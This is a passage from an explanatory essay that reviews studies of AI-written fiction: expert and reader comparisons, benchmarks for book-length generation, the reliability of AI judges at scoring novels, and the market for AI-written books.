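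Experts' agreement on individual tests averaged 0.41, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. They agreed much more on how many tests a story passed in total, with a correlation of 0.69. One expert's overall verdict on a story is therefore fairly reliable, and more reliable than their verdict on a single feature such as the ending.

The comparison put the models at a disadvantage. *The New Yorker* publishes some of the best short fiction available, and the study included no amateur writers. The models' first drafts were often too short, so the researchers had them expand each draft, up to 20 times if necessary, which may have added padding. The experts also identified more than 80 percent of the GPT stories as AI writing and may have marked them down for it. The pass rates date from 2023, and the models are now several generations old, so the results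 don't show how well current systems write.

### Training a model on one author's books

Two years later, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, found that trained readers could come to prefer AI writing. They recruited 28 writers from leading master of fine arts (MFA) programs, a common US training for literary authors. The writers and the models each wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The same 28 writers and 516 members of the public with college degrees then compared pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work.

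In the first condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers, including 20 sample passages by the author. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

The study reports its results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability p, the ratio is

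odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p] = (p / (1 − p))²

A probability of 0.58 gives an odds ratio of (0.58 / 0.42)², or about 1.9. The MFA readers' odds ratio of 0.13 for the quality of prompted text means that they chose the AI excerpt about 27 percent of the time, though it looks like an eightfold preference for human writers. The table gives all the results as percentages.

| AI excerpt preferred for | MFA readers | General readers |
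|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, prompted model | 27% | 57% |
| Writing quality, fine-tuned model | 58% | 70% |
| Matching the author's style, prompted model | 29% | 51% |
| Matching the author's style, fine-tuned model | 74% | 80% |

General readers slightly preferred the models' writing even when the models were only prompted. After fine-tuning, trained readers preferred it too, though only modestly on quality. This was partly because fine-tuning removed habits such as clichés. An AI-text detector flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones.

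The general readers agreed very little with one another about quality, with agreement of 0.08 for prompted text and 0.12 for fine-tuned text. There were enough readers to make their average preference clear, but it predicts little about what any one reader will like. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a blind quiz by *The New York Times*, in which 54 percent of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages.

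None of this shows that a fine-tuned model can plot a novel. A 450-word excerpt fills less than two pages, and the instructions described its events in detail. The fine-tuning used passages of 250 to 650 words that made sense out of context, so the model got no practice connecting chapters. The researchers acknowledge that the models of the time couldn't sustain a plot over thousands of words without human help, but argue that passages are worth testing because writers build novels from them. That is reasonable for style, but a model could write beautifully about a locked drawer in chapter three and its opening in chapter twenty without connecting the two.

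### Five passages from a book

A few recent studies have had people rate generated books. In *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), the books averaged 49,000 words. Annotators answered questions about five passages sampled from each book, then five questions about the whole book, including how surprising the ending was. The researchers note that the length can make the narrative hard to follow consistently.

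*MultiGhostBench* (2026) used a similar method, with two annotators per book. The passages scored 4.45 out of 5 for coherence and 3.73 for engagement.

A high coherence score for passages is compatible with a book full of contradictions. Suppose a 49,000-word book consists of 98 sections of 500 words, and the detective has blue eyes in one and brown eyes in another. The chance that a random sample of five sections includes both is

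(5 / 98) · (4 / 97) ≈ 0.002

or about one in 475. A loose end is even harder to catch this way, since the only evidence for it is that the drawer never comes up again.

*AutoFiction* hosts 41 generated books online and collects reviews, comments on individual chapters and paragraphs, and reading times. Its first readers liked some of the descriptions and ideas, but found that the novels often failed in long-range coherence and in their prose, with repeated concepts, distracting details and weak dialogue. These are different books from those in *MultiGhostBench*, so the contrast may have other causes, but it is what one would expect from writing with good local coherence and poor global coherence.

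### Having a model score the book

*What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (Yang and Jin, 2025) compared ways for a language model to rate a complete novel. The study used 600 novels published in 2024 and January 2025, averaging 121,000 tokens, and took their average Goodreads ratings as the standard. The books were ordinary published novels, so the study tests the AI judges rather than AI fiction.

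The simplest method is to give the model the whole book at once. It can also score each chapter separately, using a summary of the earlier ones, and average the scores. In a third method, it revises a running review after each chapter, as a reader might. In a fourth, it reads only a summary of the plot and characters and some samples of the prose.

To compare each method with Goodreads, Yang and Jin used Kendall's correlation, which looks at every possible pair of books:

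τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 0 means that the judge agreed with readers no more often than it would have by guessing, and 1 means that it ranked every pair as readers did. The last column of the table converts τ into the share of pairs that the judge ranked as readers did, assuming no ties.

| Method | τ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
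| GPT-4o, whole book at once | 0.055 | 53% |
| GPT-4o, running review | 0.109 | 55% |
| GPT-4o, summary | 0.134 | 57% |
| GPT-4o, chapter by chapter | 0.152 | 58% |
| NovelCritique, summary | 0.277 | 64% |

Yang and Jin trained NovelCritique, a small model, on 176,000 reader reviews of 450 of the books. They tested the methods on the remaining 150, but used the whole-book method only on books that fit into the context window. With so few books, guessing alone would often give a τ of around 0.05, so the whole-book scores contain almost no information. The difference between scoring chapters and scoring a summary is too small to matter.

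Both of these better methods have trouble with structure. Suppose a mystery has 30 chapters, the first 29 each score 4 out of 5, and the last, in which the solution makes no sense, scores 1. The average is 3.9, but most readers would rate the book much lower. A summary includes the ending, but it may leave out the clue that the solution contradicts, which makes the plot seem more coherent than it is.

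Goodreads is an imperfect standard too. People choose books they expect to enjoy, and a fan of the author may forgive a weak plot. Still, the judges' scores for plot and characters generally tracked readers' ratings better than their prose scores did. The judges may be worse at scoring prose. But if readers care more about plot and characters, the short excerpts in most studies mainly test prose, which is one of the less important parts of a novel.

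### Rankings of current models

Most public rankings of models' fiction rely on AI judges. EQ-Bench, a collection of AI-judged tests, has separate rankings for creative and long-form writing. *WebNovelBench*, by Lin, Zheng and Wang, has models write stories from synopses. An AI judge scores the stories on eight qualities so that they can be compared with more than 4,000 Chinese web novels. Because the synopsis supplies the plot, a good score would show that a model can carry out a plan, but not that it can make one.

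*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious claim about book-length fiction. It reports that a model built for creative writing outperformed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, two strong general models from the first half of 2026, on writing quality. Writing quality is separate from plot coherence, though, and *AutoFiction*'s readers found fault with both.

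A model's place in a ranking can also change for reasons unrelated to its stories. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes a test in which seven AI judges graded stories of 400 to 500 words from 0 to 10. The test later switched to comparing stories in pairs, which rates models relative to each other, so a model's rating could rise or fall when others joined or left the pool. Epoch AI kept the final 0-to-10 results as a historical record and stopped updating them.

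None of these rankings reliably shows which current model writes the best novel, and a ranking based on 500-word stories can't test long-range plotting.

### How far to trust an AI judge

In the 2023 study of *New Yorker* stories, the researchers also had three language models apply the 14 tests. The models' answers barely correlated with the experts'. Newer models should do better, but Yang and Jin's results show how hard it is to judge a whole novel.

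Even at the lowest randomness setting, the commercial models in that study gave the same book noticeably different scores from run to run, so Yang and Jin averaged five runs. The models' scores were also too generous. Readers gave the fantasy novel *Remedial Magic* an average of 2.9 out of 5, while GPT-4o gave its plot 3.5 and called the storytelling well paced. When the researchers asked for weaknesses as well as strengths, the models became too harsh. Their mildly favorable reviews are little help in judging whether a plot works, because they look much the same for good and bad books.

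AI judges often favor longer texts and a polished style over substance. People can also favor length. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite evidence that human evaluators prefer longer summaries, so they matched the lengths of their stories. In long fiction, a bias toward length raises the ratings of padded stories.

A judge may also prefer writing like its own. An early EQ-Bench test had AI judges score creative writing by 19 models on 36 criteria. For each judge, it listed separately a "self bias" in scoring the judge's own work and a "family bias" in scoring work by related models. Surge AI, which sells human evaluations and so has an interest in the matter, criticizes EQ-Bench for scoring creative writing with a grader based on Claude 3.7. It also objects more generally that checklists measure whether a model followed instructions, since a poem can have eight lines and be about the moon, as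 requested, and still be bad.

AI judges' most serious weakness in detecting drift is that they can miss structural faults, as the judge in the *POLARIS* study did with the story of the hacker's date. An easy test would be to replace the last chapter of a well-reviewed mystery with one in which a stranger confesses. A judge that tracks the plot should give the altered book a much lower score. If the score stayed about the same, the judge's ratings of generated novels would be poor evidence that those novels reach a goal.

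### Characters whose stories are finished

An AI judge may be more reliable when it answers a narrow question. In *CASPER in the Machine*, Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to classify the main characters of short stories on eight pairs of opposites from literary theory, including complex or simple, changing or static, and closed or open. A character is closed if the story has settled the questions about them by the end.

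The researchers collected 200 recent stories from a Reddit forum and, for each story, had Llama-70B write a prompt that it could have answered. Eight small or older models then wrote 4,400 stories from those prompts. Human experts had agreed moderately well about the categories on a separate set of stories, with an agreement score of 0.56, and the classifier was less accurate than the experts.

Most of the human stories left the main character's situation unresolved, while most of the AI stories resolved it. This was the only pair of opposing traits on which most human stories differed from most AI stories. Characters in the AI stories were also more likely to change, for example by starting sad and ending happy. Larger models created much the same kinds of character as smaller ones.

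Brei and colleagues conclude that the models take few risks and tie up loose ends. This may be partly because the researchers asked the models for a "complete" short story, while the people posting on Reddit had no such instruction.

A story can reach closure without having a narrative goal. An ending in which a sad character becomes happy could follow almost any plot. The experts in 2023 rejected at least two-thirds of the AI endings they read. The models and stories were different, but both results are consistent with models adding a conventional ending instead of preparing one particular to the story.

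This sameness goes beyond wording. *StoryScope* (2026) reports that stories by five AI models formed a group separate from human stories, even after edits to their style.

### Books on sale

People already buy AI-written novels, often without knowing it. One author, known as Coral Hart, reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in one year and sold about 50,000 copies, an average of at most about 250 per novel. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes these figures in its study of the wider market.

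One study ran detection software on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels and matched the books to their Amazon sales. None of the books disclosed whether they contained AI text. In 20 percent of them, the software attributed more than a quarter of the text to AI. These books made up 12.1 percent of sales, so on average each sold about half as many copies as a book with no detected AI text. Their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The most successful one sold 80,431 copies and brought in $643,000.

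The real share may be higher. Fine-tuned text nearly always escaped detection in the 2025 study of excerpts, so the count might not include authors who fine-tuned a model in this way.

These sales show that many readers will pay for a novel with a lot of AI text in it, and that a few such novels sell very well. They are weak evidence that the novels are coherent, because buyers decide from the cover, the description and a short preview, and a copy abandoned in chapter two counts the same as one read to the end. The publisher Hachette dropped a horror novel called *Shy Girl* in 2026, when an outside analysis attributed most of its text to AI. Someone at Hachette had presumably read it and thought it good enough to publish, but that is one book, and an editor may have improved it.

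Sales also can't show who supplied the plot. A book counts as substantially AI-written even if a person wrote nearly three-quarters of it, and a person may have outlined the rest. Coral Hart's genre also makes plotting easier, because romance readers expect the couple to end up together, so the ending is settled in advance. The number of buyers who finished a book or bought its sequel would be better evidence that the story held together.
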